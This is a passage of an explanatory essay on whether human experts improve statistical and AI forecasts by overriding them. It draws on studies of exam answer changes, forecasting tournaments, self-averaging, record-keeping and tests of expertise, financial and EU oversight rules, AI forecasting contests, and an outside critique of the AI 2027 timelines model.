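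The climate correction also moved the estimate in a comforting direction, which is a reason to look at it closely. But the proposed screen excludes models that warm too little as well as those that warm too much, and researchers have since used satellite data as evidence against the cooler ones. Corrections based on observations can also make the outlook worse. *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance* finds that, even with low emissions, the rate at which Earth is gaining heat is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s, more than ten years later than in the raw projections.

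Experts can more easily be even-handed in this way if they decide, before they see a model's output, when to distrust it. A NASA rule against using Crater for debris larger than 3 cubic inches would have excluded a reassuring result as well as an alarming one. In either case, the engineers would have needed photographs of the wing.

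## Whether the revised view beats the first one

The shuttle engineers and the climate scientists each made one judgement, which is too few to measure how often reconsidering improves an answer. Researchers can measure this with multiple-choice exams, where students answer many questions, reconsider, and are then marked against the correct answers. On average their second answers are better than their first, but the gain is small and depends on students being free to leave most answers unchanged.

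### Changing an exam answer

*Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review* (Procop, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 75 studies in which 57 percent of answer changes went from wrong to right and 21 percent from right to wrong. Most of the rest would have been changes from one wrong answer to another. According to PsyBlog's *Multiple-Choice Tests*, none of the 33 studies that Benjamin, Cavell and Shallenberger reviewed in 1984 found that changing answers lowered scores. For *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) searched students' exam papers for eraser marks and found that 51 percent of changes went from wrong to right and 25 percent from right to wrong.

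Counting eraser marks probably overstates the benefit of reconsidering an answer. As Kim (2019) notes in *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams*, a student who accidentally marks A instead of B and corrects it at once leaves the same trace as one who has reconsidered the question. Correcting such a slip nearly always helps, but it has nothing to do with judgement.

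Ouyang, Harik and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, avoided this problem by using computer logs from 27,830 people taking a US medical licensing exam. They counted a change only if the examinee had moved on to another question and come back. In a one-hour block of about 44 questions, the average examinee did the following:

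| What happened to the answer | Questions per examinee |
|---|---|
| Revisited and kept | 14.6 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 0.59 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 0.40 |
| Changed from one wrong answer to another | 0.38 |
| Changed away from the right answer and back again | 0.03 |

That is about three improvements for every two losses, a much less favourable ratio than in the 75 studies. On the questions that examinees changed, their first answers were right about 31 percent of the time and their revised answers about 44 percent. The gain over the whole block was a fifth of a question. Of the examinees who changed any answers, 45 percent gained marks and 28 percent lost them. Those with the highest total scores chose their changes somewhat better than those who failed the exam.

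In 2011, van der Linden and colleagues reported that changing answers greatly lowered test scores at every level of ability. They later acknowledged an error in their analysis. Another researcher reanalysed the data and found that 76 percent of examinees had improved their scores by changing answers.

### Knowing which answers to leave alone

Kim had shown in earlier work that changing answers helps the students who choose to do it but would harm those who keep their first answer, so this doesn't mean students should change more answers. If a student is right on 80 percent of the questions she decides to leave, forcing her to change them all would make those right answers wrong. Most of the benefit therefore comes from her ability to tell doubtful answers from sound ones.

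For this reason Kim separates reviewing an answer from changing it. A teacher can't sensibly order students to change their answers, but she can give them time to look again. A student who never reviews a question keeps her first answer, so for students who did review, the first answer shows what they would have scored without reviewing. Kim applied this logic to a statewide maths test and found that reviewing generally helped. He couldn't work out the size of the effect, because the answer sheets didn't record who had reviewed a question and kept the answer.

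Tracing a model is closer to reviewing an exam answer than to changing one, because the analyst can end up with the view she started with. In one respect, the comparison makes her revisions look more likely to be right than they are, because an exam question has only four or five possible answers, one of them right, while she can revise a forecast to any number.

Students have some sense of when a change is worth making. Procop and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which about 75 percent of the changes students felt confident about went from wrong to right. Confidence seems to be most useful if people record it at the time. In *The instinct fallacy* (2015), Feather, Zmuda and colleagues had undergraduates track their confidence on each question during a real exam, and these records were a better guide to revision than the beliefs students formed afterwards. On the questions students felt least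 sure of, more than half of the first answers they kept were wrong, one of the researchers writes in PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*. Even then, switching helps only if another answer is more likely to be right. An answer with a 40 percent chance of being right is still the best choice if each of the other three has a 20 percent chance.

Deliberation time is a less dependable signal. In one anatomy course that Procop and colleagues describe, changes from wrong to right took 45 seconds on average and changes from right to wrong took just over two minutes. In the much larger licensing exam, the corresponding times were 44 and 46 seconds.

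### Why people trust their first answer anyway

About three quarters of college students expect changing answers to lower their scores. In the 1984 review by Benjamin and colleagues, 55 percent of teaching staff agreed. In 2025, Procop and colleagues surveyed 87 directors of pathology training programs and found that a quarter believed it, a quarter didn't, and nearly half didn't know.

Kruger, Wirtz and Miller trace the belief in first instincts to regret. Students regret losing a mark by switching away from a right answer more than losing it by keeping a wrong one, because they had the mark and gave it up. Losses from switching are therefore easier to remember, and over the years they leave people with what looks like strong personal evidence for trusting their instincts. An analyst who once talked herself out of a correct forecast could draw the same false lesson.

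### When giving reasons makes a judgement worse

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) tested what happens when people have to analyse their reasons, whereas exam students can reconsider however they like. In the first study, 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts' ratings than those who just tasted and rated. In the second, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who rated every feature of every course both made choices further from expert opinion than students who did neither.

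The proposed explanation is that people asked for reasons cite whatever is easy to notice and put into words, even if it has little to do with quality. Someone might mention that a jam is lumpy, then rate it lower to match that comment. Rating every feature seems to do harm differently, by making all the options look about equally good.

Later experiments extended the finding to other choices and to forecasts. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. In *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games*, Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict real games, and those who analysed their reasons first did worse. Because these experiments used different tasks, they support the general idea but don't show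 how reliable the jam result is. The jam study was also small, and agreement with experts is a debatable standard for whether someone likes a jam.

Tracing differs from these tasks because an analyst can test many of its reasons. She can check whether someone typed 30 percent instead of 10, whereas a student can't check whether lumpiness is why she dislikes a jam. The danger is greater when the analyst has to defend her own first view. If it came from experience she can't easily describe, she may replace it with the part she can describe. The library analyst did this when she gave up an estimate based on five earlier moves because she had explained it badly.

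### When a first view is likely to be skilled

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for the signs a person notices to indicate particular outcomes, and the person needs long practice in it, with prompt and clear feedback. They added that feeling confident is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

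The library analyst who forecasts visitors meets both conditions fairly well, since weekdays and school holidays follow a pattern and she can check her forecast against the door counter every evening. She gets much weaker feedback on her forecast of the catalogue move, because she has only five moves to learn from, each takes months, and a late finish could have many causes. Bail judges get even worse feedback, because they never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released.

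The two conditions may also explain why instinct is more reliable for judging jam than for answering exam questions. People have tasted food several times a day all their lives, with immediate feedback from each mouthful. Students have had no such practice with an unfamiliar exam question.

An analyst can develop skill when the conditions are met, but that doesn't make her better than a model. A statistical formula can also use the regular patterns she learns from, and in the library's records the model's errors are still smaller than hers.

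### Revising a forecast as news arrives

The largest body of evidence on revised forecasts comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 volunteers who forecast world events, such as whether a president would leave office by a given date. The volunteers could change their probabilities at any time until the question closed. On average, they made one initial forecast and one update, which moved the probability by 20 percentage points.

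Forecasters who made frequent, small changes were the most accurate. They scored about 0.15 on the Brier scale used earlier, while those who made rare, large changes scored about 0.22. The researchers measured updating habits on one set of questions and accuracy on another, so a lucky run on a few questions can't explain the difference.

People who made small updates were already more accurate in their first forecasts and had less to correct. People who updated often began with ordinary accuracy, but their last forecasts were much better than other people's. They also logged in more and clicked on more news links, so they probably improved by learning new facts. This is good evidence for revising a view when information arrives, but it is less relevant to an analyst who reconsiders the same facts.

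Returning to a question and entering the same number again was associated with slightly lower accuracy. A forecaster who keeps confirming her view may be returning to the question without reconsidering it.

Telling forecasters to make smaller updates would be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecast as if each update had been up to 30 percent smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates made accuracy as much as 4 percent worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30 percent made it 0.3 percent better. On average, then, people updated very slightly too little, and small updates were a sign that the initial forecast was good.

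Forecasters who adjust a model's output show the opposite pattern. In sales data from Fildes and colleagues, small adjustments to the software's forecasts tended to make them worse, while large ones tended to improve them. Atanasov and colleagues offer two explanations. First, forecasters have a better sense of how much to trust their own earlier estimates than a model's. Second, company planners may make small changes to look attentive, whereas the tournament rewarded only accuracy. An analyst who changes a model's estimate from 12 weeks to 11.8 should therefore be able to give a reason for the change.

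### Averaging the two views

The revised view doesn't have to replace the first one. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half then simply dated them again. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and decide whether it was too high or too low before estimating again.

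Second estimates were hardly better than first ones. In the plain group, they were closer by 0.4 years. In the group with instructions, first estimates missed by about 130 years and second estimates were closer by 4.5 years, and even that improvement could have been chance. But the average of a student's two estimates was more accurate than the first estimate alone.

Averaging the two estimates can help even when the second is worse. If the truth is 100 and the first estimate is 110, a second estimate of 80 is twice as far off, but the average of the two is 95. Any second estimate between 70 and 110 makes the average better than the first estimate. This range extends further below 100 than above it because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel.

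Herzog and Hertwig reported that averaging a student's two answers reduced error by 4.1 percent with the special instructions and only 0.3 percent without them. White and Antonakis disputed the comparison in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each question and taken each student's median. Without the instructions, a fifth of second answers repeated the first, which counts as zero improvement, and more than half the students had a median improvement of exactly zero. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, or about 4 percent.

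In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig accept that the advantage of the instructions depends on the measure of accuracy. They argue that people's reluctance to change their minds is real and that the measure needn't hide it. Both sides agree that averaging reduces error. In the original study, averaging a student's estimate with that of another student chosen at random reduced error by 7.1 percent, so an analyst who can ask a colleague should usually ask first.

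One step in those instructions may even do harm. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine studies in which 8,465 people estimated things like the share of survey respondents who prefer politics to sports. Before their second guess, half the participants had to say whether the first had been too high or too low. This made them more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than the first. Someone who had guessed 30 percent, for example, might go down to 20. The step helped when the true answer was extreme, but most answers weren't, and for those it reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses and sometimes reversed it.

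An analyst who expects 85 and sees a model's estimate of 100 has usually decided that the estimate is too high before examining anything.

### Seeing the model's figure first

An analyst who sees the model's estimate before forming her own may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Her view then carries less information than it seems to. In the library's visitor forecasts, her estimate of 180 and the model's 200 combined to give 194. Suppose she sees the 200 first and estimates 194 instead of 180. If the library treats this as an independent view and gives it the usual weight of 0.31, it gets 198, which counts the model's estimate twice and loses about two thirds of her contribution.

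The obvious remedy is for the analyst to write down her figure before she sees the model's. The apartment-pricing experiments gave this some support, since a visible formula did no measurable harm once people had priced every apartment themselves. But people can also anchor on their own written view. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

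The record is still useful because it lets people later compare the first view with the revised one. A delay may make the analyst less stubborn about her first view. Herzog and Hertwig cite an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which averaging two guesses from the same person helped more when time had passed between them, apparently because the first guess influenced the second less. An analyst could record her figure on Monday and open the model on Thursday.

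### Looking for errors in one direction

People check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave students a paper strip that supposedly tested their saliva for an enzyme. The strip never changed colour. Students who believed this was bad news about their health took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test than students who believed it was good news.

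As the catalogue move showed, an analyst who stops looking for bugs once the estimate is close to what they expected can fix a real bug and make the estimate worse. Suppose the true value is 100, and the model has one bug that adds 10 and another that subtracts 10, so its estimate is also 100. An analyst who expects 85 finds and removes the bug that adds 10, gets 90 and stops, which leaves the estimate 10 too low.

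Her revised view has an error of 10, down from 15 for her first view, so comparing only those two would make the tracing look like a success. But the untouched model's estimate had no error. An analyst who expected 115 would have found the other bug, which was also real, removed it, and stopped at 110.

Cancelling bugs might seem too unlucky to plan for, but how much one-sided searching matters depends on how common bugs are. Suppose each of the two bugs is present with the same probability, independently of the other, and the analyst always finds and removes the one that adds 10 but never looks for the one that subtracts 10. The average size of the error is then:

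| Chance that each bug is present | Model left alone | Only the +10 bug removed | Both bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 8 | 0 |

Her one-sided search still helps when bugs are rare, because a bug usually appears alone, with no opposite bug to cancel it. When each bug has a 50 percent chance of being present, the search doesn't improve the estimate on average, and above 50 percent it makes the estimate worse. The search also introduces a bias, however common bugs are. The original model is too high as often as it is too low, but after her search it is never too high, so a series of such estimates drifts towards what she expected.

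The same drift would appear if an AI company surveyed its staff about a model and then followed up only with those who gave the alarming answer.

To guard against this, the analyst can decide before she starts how long to search, and spend half that time looking for errors in the other direction. After removing the first bug, she would ask what might be making 90 too low, as if she had expected 115. If she finds that hard to do sincerely, she can give the second half of the search to a colleague who expected a higher number.

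## How to measure whether overrides help

An analyst who searches for errors in both directions still can't tell whether her revisions are any good unless she keeps a record. For each forecast, the library needs to write down:

- the model's figure, before anyone adjusts it
- her first view, from before she saw that figure
- her revised view
- her reason for departing from the model, if she did
- the outcome

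The analyst should also fill in the record on days when she accepts the model's figure, because leaving a good forecast alone is part of the skill. She has to write down her reason before she knows the outcome, because afterward she may remember a better reason than the one she had.

### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the amount by which a person's changes reduce the error of a model's forecast. Companies commonly use it, according to Fildes and colleagues, to measure what planners' changes do to accuracy and bias. For a single forecast it is

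value added = size of the model's error − size of the final forecast's error

A positive number means the change helped. Here is an invented week at the library, with the size of each error in brackets:

| Day | Model | First view | Revised view | Reason for the revised view | Actual visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 200 (4) | 180 (24) | 190 (14) | Feels like a quiet week | 204 |
| Tuesday | 210 (36) | 250 (4) | 250 (4) | Model lacks a school visit of 40 | 246 |
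| Wednesday | 190 (4) | 170 (16) | 190 (4) | None, accepted the model | 186 |
| Thursday | 220 (36) | 200 (16) | 180 (4) | Model still counts a cancelled toddler group of 40 | 184 |
| Friday | 240 (4) | 232 (12) | 226 (18) | Feels like a quiet week | 244 |
| Saturday | 300 (6) | 330 (36) | 310 (16) | Good weather | 294 |
| Average error | 15 | 18 | 10 | | |

The value added by her revised view is 15 − 10, or 5 visitors a day. Her first view would have added 15 − 18, or −3, so using it in place of the model would have made the library's estimate less accurate. Revising her view cut her error by 8.

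Only part of that 8-visitor reduction in error came from tracing. When she opened the model she saw its figure as well as its workings, and moving towards a more accurate figure helps even someone who learns nothing else. A fixed mix of the two figures, giving her first view the weight of 0.31 calculated earlier, would have had an average error of 14.6, which accounts for 3.4 of the 8 visitors. The other 4.6 came from judging each day separately, which included finding the cancelled toddler group.

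Her overrides helped on the two days when she could name a fact the model had wrong or didn't have. On those days, Tuesday and Thursday, her estimates were each 32 visitors closer than the model's. On the three days when she had only an impression, her estimates were 10, 14 and 10 visitors further off than the model's. If she had changed the model's figure only when she could name such a fact, her average error would have been 4.3. But anyone can find a rule that fits six days once the results are known, so she should test this one over the next few months before adopting it.

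Bias should be calculated separately from accuracy, because it is an average in which errors in opposite directions cancel. The model's forecasts were 0.3 visitors too high on average, and the analyst's revised forecasts were 2 too low. Her revisions made the forecasts more accurate but slightly more biased.

The record is harder to complete when the override prevents anyone from observing the outcome, as it does when a judge detains someone. Lenders have the same problem when an underwriter turns down applicants with passing credit scores. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* suggests approving a small portion of these applicants anyway to find out whether they repay. A lender can accept some bad loans in exchange for that information, but a court could hardly release defendants it believed to be dangerous for the same purpose.

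### Good and bad overriders in one average

Suppose two analysts share the visitor forecasts equally. One reduces the model's error by 12 visitors a day and the other increases it by 8. Across all days, their overrides reduce the error by an average of 2 visitors, so the library lets both keep overriding the model. If it used the model's own figure on the second analyst's days, the average reduction would be 6. The bail judges showed the same pattern on a larger scale, since the better and worse ones overrode the algorithm about equally often.

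*Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction* examined probation officers' overrides of a risk tool for 259,571 people under US federal supervision and found that the overrides did not improve prediction. This is discouraging for the officers as a group, but the result would be the same if some officers had skill and others' mistakes cancelled it out.

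Sorting the good from the bad takes more cases than most people expect. The number depends on the true average gain, d, and on how much the value added varies from case to case, measured by its standard deviation, s. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 percent threshold, the number of cases is about

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

In the library's week, s is about 21 visitors, which gives:

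| True average gain per day | Days needed |
|---|---|
| 10 visitors | 36 |
| 5 visitors | 144 |
| 2 visitors | about 900 |

A library that opens six days a week would need nearly three years to confirm a gain of 2. The week in the table is far too short. Its average gain of 5 has a standard error of almost 9, so an analyst with no skill could easily have produced that gain.

The formula also requires independent cases. If the analyst lowers all 27 forecasts in March because she thinks the new bus timetable will keep people away, she has made one judgement, not 27. An analyst who forecasts ten different measures of AI progress from a single belief about its pace has the same problem.

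Testing many people at once can also produce false positives. If a company tests 40 planners who have no skill, on average one will look significantly better than the model by luck. The usual protection is to pick the planners who look good on one set of cases and then test them on another, much as the bail researchers compared each judge's earlier and later decisions.

### A test for information outside the record

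Forecast value added can miss useful knowledge. Suppose an outcome depends on one factor in the records and another that only the expert can see. An algorithm measures the recorded factor precisely. The expert judges both factors, but only as "high" or "low", and she is sometimes distracted. The algorithm may well be more accurate overall, even though her forecasts contain information that isn't in the records.

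Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test for this situation. In symbols, X is the recorded data, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. The hypothesis under test is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X, meaning that once we know the recorded data, the expert's prediction tells us nothing more about the outcome. The test works like this:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical or as close as possible.
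2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Work out the expert's total error on the swapped data.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and find the share of swapped datasets in which the expert has a lower error than in the real one, deciding ties at random.

If the expert uses only the recorded data, plus some random noise, then swapping her predictions for two cases with identical data should improve her accuracy as often as it reduces it. If almost every swap makes her less accurate, she must have known something that distinguished the two cases. The share from the last step is the p-value, so a share of 1 percent is strong evidence that she used more than the recorded data.

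Suppose a doctor saw ten pairs of emergency patients. The two patients in each pair had the same recorded data, but she admitted one and sent the other home, and only one of them turned out to need a bed. If she admitted the right patient in nine pairs, coin tosses would do at least that well about 1 percent of the time. If she was right in only six, coin tosses would do at least that well 38 percent of the time, and there would be no reason to think she knew anything beyond the recorded data.

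Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score based on nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but they found strong evidence that the doctors' decisions drew on information the score didn't include. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have concluded that it could do without the doctors' judgement.

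Rejecting the hypothesis shows that the expert has information worth adding to an algorithm, but not that she should be free to override it. The test swaps predictions within pairs, so it wouldn't detect that her forecasts were all 30 too high, for example. She could pass it and still make almost every forecast worse. In that case, the library should ask her what she knows and add that to the model.

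An analyst may also improve on a model and still fail the test. She may be correcting a mistake that a better model could avoid with the same records, in which case the library should repair the model. Or there may be too few pairs to detect a small but real advantage.

Good matches are usually scarce. If one patient in a pair has slightly worse test results, a doctor who notices this will seem to have private information when she has only read the chart. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive but means including poorer matches. Alur and colleagues show how this increases the risk of a false alarm.

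X can also be a model's own prediction, which makes the test useful for studying overrides. The library could pair days on which its model gave the same forecast and swap the analyst's revised forecasts within each pair. If she passed, she would be adding information that this model lacks, though perhaps only information that a better model would already use.

Schechtman and colleagues used a slightly modified version of this test for the college advisors. A pass is weaker evidence in that setting because an advisor's action may change the outcome.

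### What supervisors and lawmakers ask for

Some regulators require banks to keep part of this record. A Central Bank of Bahrain rule from 2008 requires banks to identify overrides of their credit ratings and track how those cases perform. The Central Bank of the UAE wants banks to limit the number and size of overrides, and to document and justify each one. It also requires them to recalibrate or replace any model that staff override often and by large amounts.

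The FDIC guidance quoted at the start was less strict, treating frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that a model needed revision. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) took the same approach, but US supervisors replaced it in April 2026. The replacement has no passage on overrides. It mentions "overlays" and adjustments as possible responses when a model deteriorates, and recommends comparing outputs with outcomes to check any expert judgement built into a model. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for failing to follow it.

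A rule that considers only how often people override a model can make the model worse, because frequent overrides may be wrong. Recalibrating the bail algorithm to match the judges who overrode it, for example, would mostly have copied their mistakes into the model. Frequent overrides are a good reason to investigate, but the bank needs to know the outcomes before it can decide whether to retrain the model or the staff.

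*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

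These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to override a system, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether their overrides help. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has criticised oversight rules for assuming that people can oversee algorithms well when much of the evidence suggests they can't. He argues that such rules create a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, since there is always a person to blame. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight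 works before they rely on it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a similar complaint that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

The evidence in earlier sections mostly supports Green on prediction. For example, the lie-detection participants made a good detector worse. But the child-protection workers used their discretion well, so it would be wrong to assume that people always fail. Human oversight can also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as giving a rejected applicant someone to appeal to. Where accuracy is the purpose, an agency could meet Green's demand by running the system for a trial period and publishing how much its reviewers improved the accuracy.

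### Forecasts made by AI systems

AI systems now produce forecasts that an analyst might want to overrule. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest called FutureEval in which a team of ten professional human forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals. Zero would mean the teams did equally well:

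| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally skilled, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93 percent of the time. The implied standard error is roughly 3.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as six points in either direction. Confirming a real gap of 0.26 points would take more than a thousand times as many questions.

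Although the professionals and the bots nearly tied in spring, Metaculus reported that the professionals did better on 64 percent of the 99 questions. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. An analyst who could tell in advance which questions suited the bots would have beaten both teams.

A professional who replaces a bot's forecast with her own should therefore expect almost no gain in accuracy on average. Averaging the two forecasts would probably work better, since they are about equally accurate.

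The bots' record may not carry over to other kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. On conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse about a year earlier, and the experts he spoke to thought they still trailed the best humans. He also observes that both AI and human forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and he counts that forecast among their failures. An override is less likely to help in such cases because the analyst tends to share the model's error.

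ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer to measuring overrides. Half its questions come from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, and entrants see the site's probability from ten days before their forecast is due. An entrant who submits a different probability is overriding the site's. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI entrants with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. It doesn't settle whether either group improved on the sites' probabilities.

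The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that of 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day the forecast was due, ten days more recent than the price entrants saw. Against the older price, 75 percent of the entries on the public leaderboard still did no better than someone who had copied it.

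ForecastBench also runs its own models on identical questions with and without the price. On an index where answering 50 percent to every question scores 50, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so they typically lost almost three points by changing it.

The superforecasters and an AI system called Cassi did better than the market, and each result would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. Other people had singled out both before Dominus analyzed the data, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions in a single round in July 2024.

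Neither FutureEval nor ForecastBench scores people who start from an AI's forecast and edit it. FutureEval compares forecasts that the two teams made separately, and ForecastBench shows its entrants a figure from a market. To measure human edits, an organiser would have each professional forecast a question blind, then see the bot's forecast and reasoning, and then revise. The organiser would record the professional's first probability, the bot's probability and the revised one.

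Comparing edited forecasts with the originals might take fewer questions than comparing rival teams, because edits usually leave much of the original forecast in place. In spring 2026 the gap between professionals and bots had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions, so detecting an average advantage of 2 points would take about 635 questions. If the change in score from edits had a standard deviation of only 5 points, about 50 questions would be enough to detect the same advantage.

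## Forecasters who adjust their own models of AI progress

Hardly anyone keeps records that would show whether adjusting a model's forecast improves it, but the AI Futures Project comes fairly close. This small research group builds models of AI progress and publishes their outputs. Its members also publish all-things-considered forecasts, which adjust a model's output for what the model leaves out, and they usually explain the difference.

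The members are overriding models they built themselves. An author who knows a relevant fact can usually add it to the model, so little of the gap comes from private information like the school visit. Most of it comes from things the authors found too hard to model and from a suspicion that the model is wrong in ways nobody has noticed yet.

AI Futures Project explains in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it didn't adopt other people's dates because experts disagree with one another and mostly seem not to have thought deeply about the question. In a 2023 survey, AI academics' median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the survey defined it.

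### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes the best humans at all cognitive work during 2027. Its website also included a forecast, by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, of when an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that could do the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

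The story's 2027 date came before this model and wasn't derived from it. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland said that 2027 was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the timelines forecast as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

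The simpler of the model's two versions extends a trend in time horizons. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, defines an AI's 80 percent time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the AI completes 80 percent of the time. The model worked like this:

1. Start from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Draw a doubling time at random, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9 months.
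3. Choose the shape of the trend. The authors gave roughly 40 percent to steady doubling and roughly 40 percent to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.
4. Extend the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's threshold was 1.5 months and Lifland's was 10 years.
5. Add a few months for such an AI to become cheap and fast.
6. Shorten the total, because improving AI speeds up AI research along the way.

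If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10 percent less, n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. With T at 4.5 and 167 working hours in a month, the first four steps give:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

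The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which amounts to 28 months with steady doubling but only 8 months on the faster curve. The doubling times on the faster curve total at most 45 months, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years.

The authors had several arguments for growth of this kind. One was that METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with 7 months for 2019–2025. Another was that long tasks might need few skills that shorter ones don't, so getting from one-week tasks to one-year tasks could be about twice as easy as getting from one hour to one week.

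They preferred the second version, which started with a date for AI matching the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. From there, it extended the time horizon to a lower threshold, then added time for five further gaps between that level and a superhuman coder.

### An outsider traces the model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model, based on its code and write-up. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for errors.

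Some of the faults were in the faster curve. Its doubling times shrink so quickly that the starting point hardly matters. When a Reddit user replaced the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. By the formula above, starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady rate but only 15 extra months on the faster curve. The forecasters first defended the model by pointing out that the median had moved from 2027 to 2035, which is a large change. They later conceded that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short.

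Titotal also ran the model backwards. The model assumed that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast, and that this factor would rise as AI improved. Extending the factor back to 2022 with the same equation made it so low that progress in 2025 came out about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's estimate of the speed-up from AI over that period was between 3 and 30 percent. The authors replied that they hadn't had time to study this part of the critique and that the size of the speed-up seemed reasonable to them. Their reply did not resolve the fault. Any analyst could copy Titotal's method, since a model that runs forward can often be run backwards over years whose outcomes are known.

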